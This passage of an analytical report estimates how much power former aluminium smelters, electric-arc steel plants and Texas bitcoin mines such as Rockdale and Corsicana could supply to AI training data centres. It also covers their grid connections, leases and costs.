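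Tomago, near Newcastle in New South Wales, came closer to closing. Its power contract runs to the end of 2028, and in October 2025 its operator warned that the power offers for later years were too expensive. Two months later the Australian government announced plans for a supply deal to keep it open. If that deal failed, a data centre could buy electricity in eastern Australia's wholesale market, which would make Tomago more like Hawesville than Mozal. Tomago's load is about twice Hawesville's.

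### Three different shortages in the Gulf

War cut production at three of the largest Gulf smelters in 2026. Each was short of something different, and only one of those shortages would have left electricity available to another user.

The Al Taweelah smelter in Abu Dhabi lost power when Iranian missiles and drones hit the surrounding industrial zone on 28 March. It shut down before workers could drain its cells, and molten metal solidified in the potlines (SMM, 2026, *EGA Al Taweelah Smelter to Take Up to 12 Months*). The owner, Emirates Global Aluminium (EGA), restarted the first cell on 26 May and put the cost of restoring production at around $400 million (Kitco, 2026, *EGA says its Al Taweelah aluminum smelter running at 18%*). By late August, 315 of the 1,262 cells were running, and by 1 December EGA had restored 75% of the smelter. The company aims for full production in the first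 quarter of 2027 (Jain, 2026, *EGA restarts first Al Taweelah potline as smelter restoration reaches 75%*).

Qatalum's gas supplier, QatarEnergy, first warned that deliveries would stop and then continued them at a reduced rate, so the smelter settled at about 60% of capacity (SMM's *Qatalum Shifts from Full Shutdown to 60% Capacity* (2026)). The idle 40% corresponds to about 420 MW, which is above the 300 MW threshold. But the gas needed to generate that power never arrived, so a data centre on the site would have been short of power too.

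Alba ran short of alumina when the effective closure of the Strait of Hormuz stopped deliveries by ship, and in March it shut three production lines with 19% of its capacity (Fortune, 2026). Those lines would normally use about 490 MW, enough for 350–410 MW of IT power. A missile strike then damaged the plant. Alba's *3rd Quarter Results* show production down 41% to 709,395 tonnes over the first nine months of 2026, which implies that its average load fell by more than a gigawatt. Alba has its own gas-fired power stations. As long as they had gas and were undamaged, much of that gigawatt could have gone to uses that don't need alumina, such as computing.

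None of these smelters was likely to stay idle long enough for a developer to build a data centre. Construction takes about two years, and EGA expects to repair Al Taweelah in one. A developer would also face the same military risk as the smelters. Amazon's cloud division reported outages in March after incidents at two of its data centres in the UAE, according to MEED.

### Why a power station can outlast its smelter

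Mozal bought its power from others, so it lost its supply when a contract ended. A smelter with a captive power station, one built mainly to serve it, has turbines and a fuel supply nearby. If the smelter closes, the station can still run and sell power to the grid or to a new customer next door. The station's owner has a strong incentive to find a buyer, since it earns nothing from idle turbines.

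At Al Taweelah, the smelter is being separated from its power station while both are still in use. The gas-fired station can generate 3.1 GW, more than the smelter's estimated load. In November 2025 EGA agreed to sell the station and its desalination equipment for $1.9 billion to a joint venture of TAQA, Abu Dhabi's main power company, and DUBAL Holding, a state investment firm. The state power buyer, EWEC, will take all the station's output until 2049. EGA will become an ordinary customer with a 24-year contract for 23 TWh a year, according to EnterpriseAM's *EGA to get more clean power through new agreements*. That is an average of 2,630 MW, enough for 1,880–2,190 MW of IT power.

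The lines between the site and the grid matter as much as the sale. In 2025 they could carry 640 megavolt-amperes (MVA), which is at most 640 MW. With the smelter off, most of the 3.1 GW station's power would have had nowhere to go unless another large user was next to it. TAQA is raising the capacity to 3,360 MVA by 2027 (Saudi Gulf Projects, 2025, *EGA, TAQA, DUBAL Holding and EWEC sign agreements to decarbonise aluminium production*). After that, the grid could absorb the station's whole output if the smelter closed. EWEC could then sell the power to a data centre anywhere in Abu Dhabi, and the smelter's land would lose much of its special value.

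Abu Dhabi is building new power supply with AI in mind. One project combines 5.2 GW of solar panels with 19 GWh of batteries to deliver 1 GW around the clock, according to Gulf Construction. A list of power stations by peak output would show about five times the project's continuous supply.

Captive stations also make hidden AI clusters harder to find. A data centre supplied directly by one might not appear in a grid operator's load records. Company totals can omit these stations too. TAQA, for example, excludes 1 GW of captive power at Sohar, Oman, from the 73.3 GW of generation it reports. Inspectors would need records of gas deliveries or images of cooling equipment to notice that computers had replaced potlines.

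### Shandong's coal stations

China has the largest example of smelters moving away from their power stations. In 2019 China Hongqiao, whose smelters in Shandong province ran largely on their own coal-fired stations, announced it would move about 2 million tonnes a year of capacity to Yunnan, a south-western province with abundant hydropower. China caps total smelting capacity, so a company that opens a potline in Yunnan must close an equivalent one elsewhere. The closed lines are therefore unlikely to restart.

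Chinese smelters typically use about 13.5 MWh per tonne, which puts the displaced load at roughly 3,100 MW, or 2,200–2,570 MW of IT power. This total covers several plants over several years, so it is a poor guide to the load at any one of them. Hongqiao kept other smelters in Shandong that can use the same power stations, and some old coal units may have shut along with the potlines.

A Chinese developer would need only about 6–7% of the load that moved to reach the 150 MW threshold, the more realistic one for a leading Chinese run. One closed potline with a working coal unit beside it could be enough. The smelters that went to Yunnan became vulnerable to drought, as Mozal is, and it forced them to cut production several times between 2021 and 2023.

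### Europe's closed smelters

Europe's larger closed smelters are much smaller than Mozal. The table assumes 14–15 MWh per tonne of aluminium. For Rheinwerk, it uses output from before the 2022 cuts, so the grid connection may be larger than estimated.

| Smelter | Stopped | Tonnes a year | Former load (MW) | IT power (MW) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lynemouth, England | 2012 | 178,000 | 280–300 | 200–250 |
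| Slovalco, Slovakia | 2023 | 175,000 | 280–300 | 200–250 |
| Portovesme, Italy | 2012 | 150,000 | 240–260 | 170–210 |
| Rheinwerk, Germany | 2023 | 140,000 | 220–240 | 160–200 |

All four pass the 150 MW threshold on their old loads, and none reaches 300 MW. Alcoa's San Ciprián smelter in Spain is larger, at 228,000 tonnes, and could have supported 260–325 MW of IT power. But Alcoa was restarting it in 2025, so it was no longer a candidate.

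The Lynemouth smelter had its own coal power station of about 420 MW, which outlasted it. New owners converted the station to burn wood pellets, and it returned to service in 2018, six years after the smelter last produced metal. At its original size, the station could have supported 300–350 MW of IT power, enough to pass a threshold that the smelter's own load did not. But the electricity goes to the national grid, and a developer who bought the old smelter land would have no more claim to it than any other customer.

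## Electric-arc steel plants

Electric-arc steel plants usually have much smaller grid connections than aluminium smelters, although a large furnace can draw more than 200 MW while it melts scrap. Melting takes roughly 440 kWh per tonne of steel, less than a thirtieth of what a smelter needs for a tonne of aluminium. A scrap-melting plant would have to make nearly 19 million tonnes of steel a year to use as much electricity as Mozal did. Mobarakeh, Iran's largest steelmaker and one of the biggest arc-furnace plants in the world, made 7.1 million tonnes in 2025, according to Argus Media.

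Arc furnaces are known partly for disturbing the grid. ABB's *Static var compensation* describes how Big River Steel in Arkansas needed special equipment to reduce this disturbance. But a very disruptive load is not necessarily very large.

### One heat, from charging to tapping

Steelmakers call each batch a heat. A crane drops a bucket of scrap into the open furnace, the roof swings shut, and graphite electrodes come down through it. The operator starts at a low voltage because the first arcs burn near the top of the pile and could damage the roof. Once the electrodes have bored into the scrap, the scrap around them shields the furnace from the arcs, and the operator can raise the power to its maximum. The crane often adds a second bucket. When all the scrap is liquid, workers take samples and adjust the steel's temperature and chemistry. They then tilt the furnace to pour the steel into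 a ladle, and inspect the lining and electrodes before loading the next batch.

A heat takes about an hour, and the arc is on for perhaps 40 minutes of that. Tenova, an engineering company, designed a 300-tonne furnace for the Italian steelmaker Arvedi to need 37 minutes of power per heat, according to Machinery Market's *Record-breaking electric arc furnace fires up* (2020). At 440 kWh per tonne, each heat uses 132 MWh, so the furnace would average about 214 MW while the arc is on.

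### From transformer rating to megawatts

Every arc furnace has its own transformer, which turns the plant's medium-voltage supply into a very large current at low voltage. Manufacturers rate these transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), voltage multiplied by current. Some of that current only builds up and collapses magnetic fields around the cables and electrodes, and melts nothing. The power factor is the fraction of the rating that does useful work:

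MW = MVA × power factor

GE Vernova's *Arc Furnace Power Transformers* (2025) covers transformers from 10 to 300 MVA. An arc furnace typically has a power factor of about 0.7–0.85. At 0.8, a 300 MVA transformer supplies 240 MW. As a rough guide to furnace size, melting scrap can take slightly more than 1 MVA per ton, according to SGB-SMIT's *The so far largest furnace transformer from Regensburg passes heat run test*.

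For a plant that makes 1.5 million tonnes a year, the calculation goes as follows:

1. At 440 kWh per tonne, the furnace uses 660,000 MWh a year, an average of 75 MW.
2. If it runs for 7,500 hours a year, it makes 200 tonnes an hour, or one 200-tonne heat.
3. Each heat takes 88 MWh. Delivering that in 40 minutes requires 132 MW.
4. At 1 MVA per ton, the transformer would be rated at about 200 MVA, which gives 160 MW at a power factor of 0.8.

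The furnace therefore peaks at about 130–160 MW, around twice its average. Even the peak would support only 94–133 MW of IT power across the two PUE values, below the 150 MW threshold. The rolling mills and other equipment add to the plant's load, but probably not enough to change its class much.

Few plants make the 3.6–4.2 million tonnes a year needed for their furnaces' average load to reach that threshold. The Chinese producer Hubei Shunle makes two million tonnes of reinforcing bar a year with two furnaces, one of which set a world record for heats per day, according to Millennium Steel's *EAF Quantum Supplied by Primetals Technologies Sets World Record at Hubei Shunle* (2025). At 440 kWh per tonne, the two furnaces together would average 100 MW, and probably less because hot exhaust gas preheats the scrap.

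### Rotherham

Liberty Steel, the former owner of the Speciality Steel works at Rotherham in northern England, called it one of the country's "most electro-intensive industrial sites". The works has two arc furnaces that can together make 1.1 million tonnes of liquid steel a year, according to Eurometal's *Blastr bids to buy Speciality Steels UK*. At full output, the furnaces would average only 55 MW. Under the worked example's assumptions, they would draw about 97 MW when both were melting, enough for 69–81 MW of IT power. The site's connection may be larger, but its owners do not seem to have published a rating. The connection would have to be roughly twice the estimated peak to pass the lowest threshold.

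The larger furnace at Rotherham dates from 1993 and can make 800,000 tonnes a year. The previous owners mothballed it in 2015, and Liberty restarted it in 2018 (Rothbiz (2018)). In 2021 the parent company wanted to expand the plant to two million tonnes a year (GFG Alliance (2021)). Even at that size, the plant would have drawn only about 176 MW at its peak, enough for 126–147 MW of IT power.

The works has been largely dormant since 2024, according to Eurometal's *Norway's Blastr ready to reboot steelmaking at dormant UK EAF plant*, and its operating company went into liquidation in August 2025. Blastr, a Norwegian start-up, was reportedly the preferred bidder in April 2026. In September the government decided it could not support the proposed sale and would work towards buying the company itself. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Government moves to acquire Speciality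 Steel UK* (2026) lists steelmaking, advanced manufacturing and regeneration among the possible uses but does not mention data centres, though regeneration could include one.

Rotherham could not have hosted the GPT-6 Astra run, but it would still be useful to an AI developer with modest needs. At its estimated peak power, the site could run about 32,000–37,000 GB200 GPUs, roughly four times as many as Microsoft used to train MAI-Base-1.

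### The largest furnaces and plants

Alstom built a 300 MVA transformer for a steelworks at Iskenderun, Turkey, and described it as the largest special transformer in the world at the time. It helps melt about 250 tons of scrap per heat. According to Hitachi Energy, Baosteel's Zhanjiang works in China has a 200 MVA furnace transformer and a 40 MVA transformer for the ladle furnace, which refines the steel after tapping.

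Nippon Steel has ordered a 340-ton furnace for its Yawata works in Japan, and Machinery Market's *Tenova/GE Vernova to supply the world's largest EAF* (2026) says it will be the most powerful in the world. At 1 MVA per ton, it would draw about 270 MW. After conversion to IT power, that exceeds the 150 MW threshold but not the 300 MW one. To reach 300 MW of IT power, a single furnace would need a transformer of about 450–525 MVA, far above GE Vernova's current range.

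Venezuela's largest steelmaker, Sidor, makes steel from direct-reduced iron, which is ore from which a gas has removed the oxygen without melting it (Global Energy Monitor). During a severe drought around 2010, Sidor planned to shut two furnaces to save about 200 MW, or about 100 MW each, according to SteelOrbis' *Venezuela to decrease steel output due to energy shortage*. The government wanted the cut because the reservoir behind the country's main hydroelectric dam was dangerously low, so the idle furnaces did not free 200 MW for another user.

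Mobarakeh provides the best available upper estimate of a whole plant's load. At 440 kWh per tonne, its 2025 output implies an average furnace load of about 360 MW. Direct-reduced iron takes more electricity to melt than scrap, and at 600 kWh per tonne the average would be about 490 MW. Mobarakeh's furnaces may therefore have used about as much power as Hawesville's potlines did. A plant with many furnaces has a steadier load, because some melt while others are being emptied or charged.

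Mobarakeh's power supply is larger than its furnaces alone would need. Argus Media lists two power units of 914 MW and 250 MW, or 1,164 MW in total. If a data centre could use all of it, that would support 830–970 MW of IT power, just short of the gigawatt threshold. But strikes in March 2026 damaged both units, and a second attack on 31 March stopped every production line, as bne IntelliNews' *Iran's largest steelmaker Mobarakeh halts all production after second strike* (2026) reported. By November, Iran was restoring its damaged metal plants, according to Press TV's *Metafo 2026* (2026), an Iranian state media report. The site had lost both its steel production and part of its power supply, so the shutdown did not free 1,164 MW for computing.

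The table compares these sites using a power factor of 0.8 where only a transformer rating is available. The IT power range covers PUEs of 1.2 and 1.4.

| Site | Basis for the estimate | Load (MW) | IT power (MW) | Highest threshold passed |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Rotherham | Annual capacity, converted to peak | 97 | 69–81 | None |
| Two Sidor furnaces | Planned power saving | 200 | 143–167 | 150 MW at the lower PUE |
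| Baosteel Zhanjiang | 240 MVA of transformers | 192 | 137–160 | 150 MW at the lower PUE |
| Iskenderun | 300 MVA transformer | 240 | 171–200 | 150 MW |
| Yawata (on order) | Furnace size | 272 | 194–227 | 150 MW |
| Mobarakeh | Annual output, average load | 360–490 | 255–405 | 150 MW, possibly 300 MW |

### Steelton and the data centre buyers

Nobody appears to have finished converting an arc-furnace steel plant into an AI data centre. The most concrete proposal is for Steelton, a Pennsylvania plant that the American steelmaker Cleveland-Cliffs has closed. In July 2025 the company was exploring a sale of Steelton and two other idled sites, according to Recycling Today. Its chief financial officer, Celso Goncalves, said all three offered data centre developers "access to power and water with the infrastructure already in place", Manufacturing Dive reported.

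Goncalves's remark implies that a buyer could reuse Steelton's connection, but he was trying to sell the site and did not say how many megawatts it had. A developer would need 180–210 MW there to pass the lowest threshold. Steelton's furnace made steel for rails, and a plant of ordinary size would probably have less than that.

Cleveland-Cliffs later told employees that it would close Steelton permanently, with a formal announcement planned for January 2026 (SteelOrbis' *Cleveland-Cliffs Steelton plant to officially close early 2026* (2025)). By then the site had another possible use besides a data centre. The company had signed a preliminary agreement with a foreign steelmaker, and Recycling Today reported speculation that the agreement might involve Steelton.

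### Why blast-furnace sites are different

Riverdale in Illinois, another site on offer, belongs to the older blast-furnace route. A blast furnace gets most of its energy from coke, a fuel made from coal, and gives off a gas that the steelworks can burn to make electricity. Cleveland-Cliffs plans to do this at its Middletown works in Ohio and expects to buy less grid power as a result, according to SteelOrbis' *Cleveland-Cliffs to invest $1 billion in Middletown Works blast furnace upgrade*. If the blast furnace closes, the gas stops, so a buyer might get a power station with no fuel and a grid connection much smaller than the size of the works suggests.

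Port Talbot in Wales shows how much new electrical infrastructure an arc-furnace plant can need. Tata Steel is replacing its blast furnaces there with a 320-tonne arc furnace, due to start in 2028 (AIST's *Tata Steel Project Turns to ABB for Power Supply, Electromagnetic Stirring Technologies* (2025)). National Grid proposes to extend a nearby substation and connect it to a new one on Tata's land. Tata signed the connection offer in May 2024 and expected the power by the end of 2027, according to S&P Global's *Tata Steel signs connection offer with ESO* (2024). A developer who bought a closed arc-furnace plant with enough grid capacity might avoid that three-and-a-half-year wait.

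### Can a connection built for peaks run all day?

A data centre would hold its load near the peak for weeks, while an arc furnace stops every hour or so. Whether the grid connection can carry this steadier load depends mainly on heat. An overhead line warms up within minutes, so its designers have to size it for nearly continuous melting power. A large transformer takes hours to warm up, so its designers could rely on the pauses to keep it cool.

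Heating in the windings rises with the square of the current. If a load draws power P for a fraction f of the time and almost nothing otherwise, the constant load that produces the same heat is:

Equivalent constant load = P × √f

The furnace in the worked example draws 132 MW for two-thirds of the time, which is equivalent to a constant 108 MW. A main transformer with no spare capacity could therefore lose about 18% of its apparent capacity in a conversion. The loss may be smaller in practice because data centres have a power factor close to 1, so they need less current per megawatt than an uncorrected arc furnace. That gain disappears if the steel plant already has power-factor correction equipment like Big River's.

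Furnace transformers are built for hard use. SGB-SMIT's 124 MVA unit has to sustain the arc for up to an hour, or longer, and it passed a heat-run test, in which engineers load a transformer until its temperature levels off. But a data centre cannot readily use a furnace transformer because of its output. Iskenderun's, for example, delivers only about 1,100–1,700 volts at an enormous current. A developer would keep the lines and main substation and replace most of the equipment downstream.

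Contract terms could be a tighter limit than heat. Running at a constant 132 MW would use 75% more energy a year than the example plant, and much of the increase would come when other customers also need power. At Rotherham, Liberty once scheduled its furnace to run only between 11pm and 6am, when electricity was cheaper. If the larger furnace ran at its full rate in those hours, it would average about 14 MW over the whole day but peak at around 70 MW. A utility that had planned around night-time melting might not be able to supply 70 MW on a winter evening, even over the same lines.

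A constant load does have an advantage where network charges are fixed. Britain used to base one large transmission charge on use at peak times, which a steel plant could avoid by running at night. The charge is now a fixed fee. In 2021, GFG Alliance, which was lobbying for relief, predicted that the change would raise this charge by 83–1,440% at some of its sites. Even if its estimate was too high, a plant that runs for seven hours a day pays much more per megawatt-hour than a data centre that runs all day.

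A developer that needs more capacity than the old agreement allows loses much of the benefit of buying an existing site. A witness told a UK Parliament committee that steel plants seeking a connection often have to provide financial security for the cost of the work, and that final prices are well above the first quote.

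## Rockdale and Corsicana, Texas: two of the largest bitcoin mines

The former Alcoa property in Rockdale, a small town in central Texas, has housed an aluminium smelter, two bitcoin mines and, since January 2026, a small AI data centre. Riot Platforms, the American company that owns one of the mines, built another at Corsicana, about 100 miles to the north, intending it to be the largest in the world. In November 2026 Riot leased Corsicana to an AI developer. The lease covers 910 MW of IT power, more than twice what Anthropic will have at Hawesville.

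### Rockdale's smelter and its two mines

Alcoa's Rockdale smelter could make 267,000 tonnes of aluminium a year. At 15–16 MWh per tonne, it would have drawn about 460–490 MW, similar to Hawesville. That supply would have supported roughly 330–410 MW of IT power. Alcoa stopped production at the end of 2008, closed the plant permanently in 2017 and sold the property in 2021.

The Sandow coal-fired power station, with more than 1,100 MW of capacity, stood next to the smelter. It closed in early 2018, a few months after Alcoa ended its power contract. But the high-voltage lines that had carried Sandow's surplus to the rest of Texas could also bring power in, which is probably why the site's later users could get far more electricity than the smelter ever needed.

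Two mining companies now work side by side there, and both call their site Rockdale. Bitdeer, which began as part of the Chinese mining-machine maker Bitmain, has listed its mine at 563 MW. Riot's mine is larger, with a potential of 700 MW of gross power according to Foley, the law firm that represented Riot when it bought the land under the mine. Together the two mines could draw about 1,260 MW, more than two and a half times the smelter's load. Miners usually switch off on the afternoons when Texas is shortest of power, so these figures don't prove that the local grid could supply 1,260 MW around the clock.

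### AMD's lease and a larger one beside it

In January 2026 Riot leased part of Rockdale to AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips. The lease started at 25 MW of IT power. AMD could add 75 MW and had the first right to another 100 MW, for a maximum of 200 MW, according to Blockspace's *Riot Inks AI Hosting Deal with AMD*. AMD soon took up 25 MW of its option, Riot's chief executive, Jason Les, told investors, according to MarketBeat's *Riot Platforms Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Riot delivered the first 25 MW by May 2026 and planned to deliver another 10 MW in November and the last 15 MW in May 2027.

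AMD's 50 MW will need 60–70 MW of facility power, about a tenth of Riot's 700 MW. The full 200 MW would use 34–40% of the 700 MW. AMD designs chips and is not known for training frontier models, so it may want the space mainly to test hardware and software.

A second tenant has signed a much larger lease. Riot Platforms (2026) announced in August that "one of the world's leading frontier AI labs" had leased 191 MW of IT power at Rockdale for 20 years, in a deal worth about $9.1 billion. Riot did not name the lab, but Bloomberg reported that it was Anthropic, according to The Block's *Riot Platforms stock jumps 25% after-hours on $9.1 billion AI deal* (2026). Riot expects to deliver 96 MW in December 2027 and the rest by June 2028.

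The table compares the stages of Rockdale's history. For the smelter and the mines, the IT power is what an AI data centre could get from the same supply at PUEs of 1.4 and 1.2. For the leases, it is the contracted amount.

| Use of the site | Site or facility power (MW) | IT power (MW) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alcoa smelter, until 2008 | 460–490 | 330–410 |
| Bitdeer's mine | 563 | 402–469 |
| Riot's mine | 700 | 500–583 |
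| AMD, delivered by May 2026 | 30–35 | 25 |
| AMD, contracted for May 2027 | 60–70 | 50 |
| AMD, if it takes everything on offer | 240–280 | 200 |
| Unnamed AI lab, June 2028 | 229–267 | 191 |

Riot's connection could therefore support a leading 2026 training run, but neither tenant has leased enough power for one. The AI lab's 191 MW passes the 150 MW threshold but would run about 88,000 GB200 GPUs, slightly fewer than the minimum OpenAI disclosed for GPT-6 Astra. That capacity will not be complete until almost two years after the model's release. A new tenant could still lease at least 259 MW of IT power at Riot's part of Rockdale, unless AMD claims its remaining 150 MW first.

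### Corsicana, from mine to AI campus

Riot planned Corsicana as a 1,000 MW mine on open land rather than at a former smelter. By March 2026 it had energised the first 400 MW, according to *Riot Platforms Maintains Bitcoin Focus as Infrastructure Costs Surge* (2026). Quartr's *Riot Platforms (RIOT) Q4 2025 earnings summary* reports that Riot expected to expand the substation to the full 1,000 MW within 12 months, or by early 2027.

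The share of the campus meant for AI has grown quickly. According to earlier reports, Riot would turn over about two-thirds of it, which roughly matches the 600 MW it had not yet energised for mining. Its first firm commitment, announced in October 2025, was much smaller, covering the shells of two data centre buildings with 112 MW of IT power between them (Riot Platforms, 2025). By August 2026 it had a non-binding agreement with one tenant for the whole gigawatt, according to Barchart's *Riot Platforms Re-Wires the Ledger for a $9B AI Power Play*. On 4 November it announced a signed 15-year lease for 910 MW of IT power, about eight times the October 2025 figure.

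Riot again described the tenant only as a frontier AI lab. 品傳媒's *Riot與前沿AI實驗室簽910MW、15年租約 長期合約營收達380億美元* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the announcement, says it is the same lab that leased 191 MW at Rockdale. If both this report and Bloomberg's are right, Anthropic has leased about 1,500 MW of IT power at Rockdale, Corsicana and Hawesville.

The lease covers 332 acres, and Riot will hand over the capacity in three stages:

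| Handover | Added IT power (MW) | Total IT power (MW) | GB200 GPUs the total could run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| September 2027 | 400 | 400 | 184,000 |
| January 2028 | 200 | 600 | 276,000 |
| July 2028 | 310 | 910 | 419,000 |

The first stage alone passes the 300 MW threshold, and by January 2028 the campus should have twice that. The final total of 910 MW is 9% short of 1,000 MW. Using all of it for three months would give about 5.2–6.6 × 10²⁷ operations, 10–13 times the compute of Grok 4's training run.

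Corsicana also comes closer than Hawesville to keeping up with the growing power needs of frontier training runs. A gigawatt campus would meet the low end of EPRI's forecast for the power a leading run will need in 2028. A single tenant has leased the whole campus, so one run wouldn't require several companies to give up their space.

However, these dates are for powered land, which means the landlord provides a site with electricity and the tenant is usually responsible for much of the data centre itself. 品傳媒 reports construction costs of about $6 million per megawatt, well below the $9.5–10 million that TeraWulf estimated for finished buildings and infrastructure at Hawesville. The tenant probably still has much to build and install after each handover, or at least in parallel with it. As an indication of how long this takes, the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural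 Barriers Project Details Page* (2026) lists a new two-storey, $400 million data centre at Corsicana with work running from April 2026 to May 2028.

### Why Riot is giving up the mine

Mining has become a poor use of Riot's power. In the second quarter of 2026, Riot spent about $49,900 in direct costs to mine each bitcoin, which was worth about $71,700. Including depreciation of its mining machines, the cost was about $90,600. Riot ignores depreciation when deciding whether to run the machines, because switching them off would not recover the money, but it matters a great deal when deciding whether to buy new ones.

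The Corsicana lease will bring Riot an average of about $1.8 billion a year, nearly four times its annualized mining revenue from all sites in the third quarter of 2026. The tenant will pay most of the operating costs and will owe rent on all 910 MW regardless of how much it uses.

Riot loses little by retiring its machines on this schedule. It depreciates them over three years, and by the last handover in July 2028 about 85% of their June 2026 book value will be gone. Riot might also keep mining on the original 400 MW while the tenant moves into the 600 MW added later, since the first two stages together are close to that size.

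Riot has found it harder to raise the money than to free up the power. It sold 20,264 bitcoin in the first nine months of 2026 for about $1.5 billion, mainly to pay for data centres, according to NewsBTC's *Riot Sells More Than 20,000 Bitcoin as AI Data-Centre Contracts Reach $38B* (2026). At Corsicana, Riot will contribute about $2 million per megawatt and hopes to borrow the other $4 million per megawatt against the project, which the tenant will repay. If lenders refuse, the tenant has to provide that money and recover it through lower rent.

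### How much of the gigawatt reaches the computers

A bitcoin mine uses nearly all of its electricity for computing and a few per cent for fans or pumps. An AI data centre uses a larger share for cooling and other overhead, so on the same connection it has less power for computing than the mine had.

Riot has given two very different figures for how much IT power Corsicana can support. In August, it expected one gigawatt of utility power to yield about 756 MW of IT power, a PUE of 1.32. The November lease is for 910 MW, which would mean a PUE of 1.10 if the utility supply is still one gigawatt. That would be a very low peak PUE for central Texas, where August afternoons can pass 38 °C.

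Supplying 910 MW of IT power would take 1,092 MW from the grid at a peak PUE of 1.2, or 1,274 MW at 1.4. Riot may have found more power since August, or the tenant may plan to generate some on site or be willing to run fewer chips on the hottest days. If none of these is true, 714–833 MW is a better estimate of the IT power the campus can support. Corsicana passes the middle threshold and misses the highest one whether it supports 910 MW or 714–833 MW.

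The need for spare equipment can further reduce a site's usable capacity. If a substation has ten 100 MW transformers, a miner can load all ten and accept that a fault in one will stop a tenth of its machines. A data centre would normally keep one in reserve, which leaves 900 MW to divide by the PUE.

### What a mine lacks

Mining machines work independently and can stop at any time, so miners can put them in plain sheds with a slow internet connection. A mine has enough power for a training cluster, but most of the infrastructure between the substation and the chips has to change.

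Cooling is the most obvious difference, though some mines already use liquid. Riot uses immersion cooling in Texas and Kentucky, according to The Energy Mag's *Riot Platforms Details Q2 2026 Results* (2026). Immersion systems submerge whole machines in tanks of fluid that doesn't conduct electricity. Nvidia's GB200 racks instead pipe coolant to metal plates on top of the chips, so they can't use the tanks. Each rack is the size of a large wardrobe and gives off as much heat as about 40–50 mining machines. Some of the outdoor equipment that releases heat might be reusable, but AI chips generally need cooler liquid than mining machines do.

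Each rack also weighs about 1.4 tonnes. A concrete floor on the ground may carry that weight, but the upper storey of a building like the one in the Texas record needs to be designed for it.

Much of the remaining work is networking, which a mine barely needs. During training, the GPUs repeatedly exchange results and wait for one another before going on, so they need very fast links between racks. A run that fills the whole campus also needs these links between buildings. Epoch AI therefore adds 14% to server power to cover switches and other IT equipment.

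Power failures are more expensive for a training cluster than for a mine. The cluster's computers depend on one another, so losing power in one room may stop the whole run, whereas the other rooms of a mine would keep earning money. Data centres therefore use batteries to supply power for the few minutes it takes generators to start, and they bring power to the computers along more than one path. Riot's 191 MW building at Rockdale will follow the Tier 3 standard, which requires enough duplicate equipment that staff can repair any part of the power or cooling system without shutting down the computers. Full backup for a gigawatt would take more than 300 generators of 3 MW each, so a developer might protect only the cooling pumps, the network and the stored data.

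Riot converted an existing mining building at Rockdale for AMD and estimated the cost at $89.8 million, or $3.6 million per megawatt of IT power. This is much less than TeraWulf's estimate for new construction, but it probably excludes some of the cost, since Riot also earned $18.3 million in one quarter from fitting out space for its tenant. Riot has chosen a purpose-built data centre for the larger Rockdale lease and new construction at Corsicana. Conversion seems to suit small projects that need power within months.

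### How miners earn money by switching off

Texas miners have three ways to profit from pausing mining. The simplest is to sell power back. Suppose a miner has a contract for electricity at $40 per MWh and can mine $80 of bitcoin with each MWh. On a normal day it mines and keeps $40 per MWh. If a heatwave pushes the wholesale price to $500, it can stop mining, sell the power and keep $460. Riot says its fixed-price contracts let it cut its load in this way, and its suppliers take the resulting credits off its power bills.

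Miners also get paid for being ready to stop, even if the grid operator never asks them to. Riot Platforms' *Riot Announces November 2025 Production and Operations Updates* (2025) shows that Riot earns these payments from both ERCOT and MISO, which serves its Kentucky mines.

The third way is to avoid transmission charges. ERCOT identifies the 15 minutes of highest demand on its grid in each month from June to September. A large customer's share of the next year's transmission costs depends on how much power it used in those four periods. Nobody knows in advance exactly when they will fall, so miners switch off for a few hours on every afternoon that seems likely to include one. A miner that is off during all four pays almost nothing for transmission the next year.

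The credits greatly reduce the cost of mining a bitcoin. The table does not include the avoided transmission charges, which appear only as a lower power bill.

| Quarter | Power credits | Bitcoin mined | Direct cost per bitcoin | Cost without the credits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July–September 2025 | $31.0 million | 1,406 | $46,300 | $68,400 |
| January–March 2026 | $21.0 million | 1,473 | $44,600 | $58,900 |
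| April–June 2026 | $10.1 million | 1,587 | $49,900 | $56,200 |
| July–September 2026 | $24.7 million | 1,637 | $39,300 | $54,400 |

The credits cut direct costs by about a third in the summer of 2025 but by only 11% in the spring of 2026, because the grid needs them less in mild weather. In the summer quarter, Riot paid 3.2 cents per kWh after credits and ran its machines at 86% of capacity, according to the *Riot Platforms, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*.

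Those figures also give a rough estimate of Riot's electricity use. The company's direct cost of mining bitcoin was about $65 million. If $16 million of that was for things other than power, as in the previous quarter, power cost $49 million after credits. At 3.2 cents per kWh, that is about 1.5 million MWh, or an average load of nearly 700 MW across all of Riot's mines. The $31 million of credits therefore lowered Riot's power price by about 2 cents per kWh, from about 5.2 cents.

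### What a load that never pauses costs

An AI tenant that runs through every peak gives up these savings. At 2 cents per kWh, a tenant drawing a constant gigawatt would lose about $175 million a year in credits. It would also pay its full share of transmission costs, which would add another $70 million at a rate of around $70 per kilowatt.

Losing savings of $245 million a year on a gigawatt of power would be ruinous for a miner, but it would add less than 4% to the Corsicana tenant's costs for rent, servers and networks. The tenant's rent averages $1.8 billion a year. At Epoch AI's estimate of $26 billion per gigawatt, servers and networks for 910 MW would cost about $4.7 billion a year over five years.

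Stopping would cost the tenant far more. Epoch AI's full capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, again spread over five years, comes to about $870 per megawatt of computing for each idle hour. After allowing for cooling and losses, electricity would have to reach roughly $620–720 per MWh before it made sense to switch off and sell the power. ERCOT assumed that miners stop at $80.26. Texas prices occasionally rise far above $700 in an emergency, but the tenant would stop for only a few hours a year, whereas Riot's mines ran 14% below capacity for a whole quarter.

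Switching from mining to AI is harder on the grid because ERCOT could no longer count on the load to fall when power is expensive. A fully converted Corsicana would still draw around a gigawatt at those times, about 1% of the state's summer peak demand, and power stations elsewhere would have to supply it. Les described Riot's power capacity in August as "already fully approved and energized", but Corsicana's substation had yet to reach its full gigawatt. Even where approval is complete, supplying a mine does not necessarily prove that the grid can carry the same load during the most strained hour of the year.

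Backup generators could restore some of the flexibility. When the grid is short of power, the tenant could run its computers on them, if its air permit allowed more than emergency use. It could also pause less urgent work, such as experiments, and keep the main training run going.

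## Abilene, Sweetwater, Helios and Pecos: gigawatt sites in West Texas

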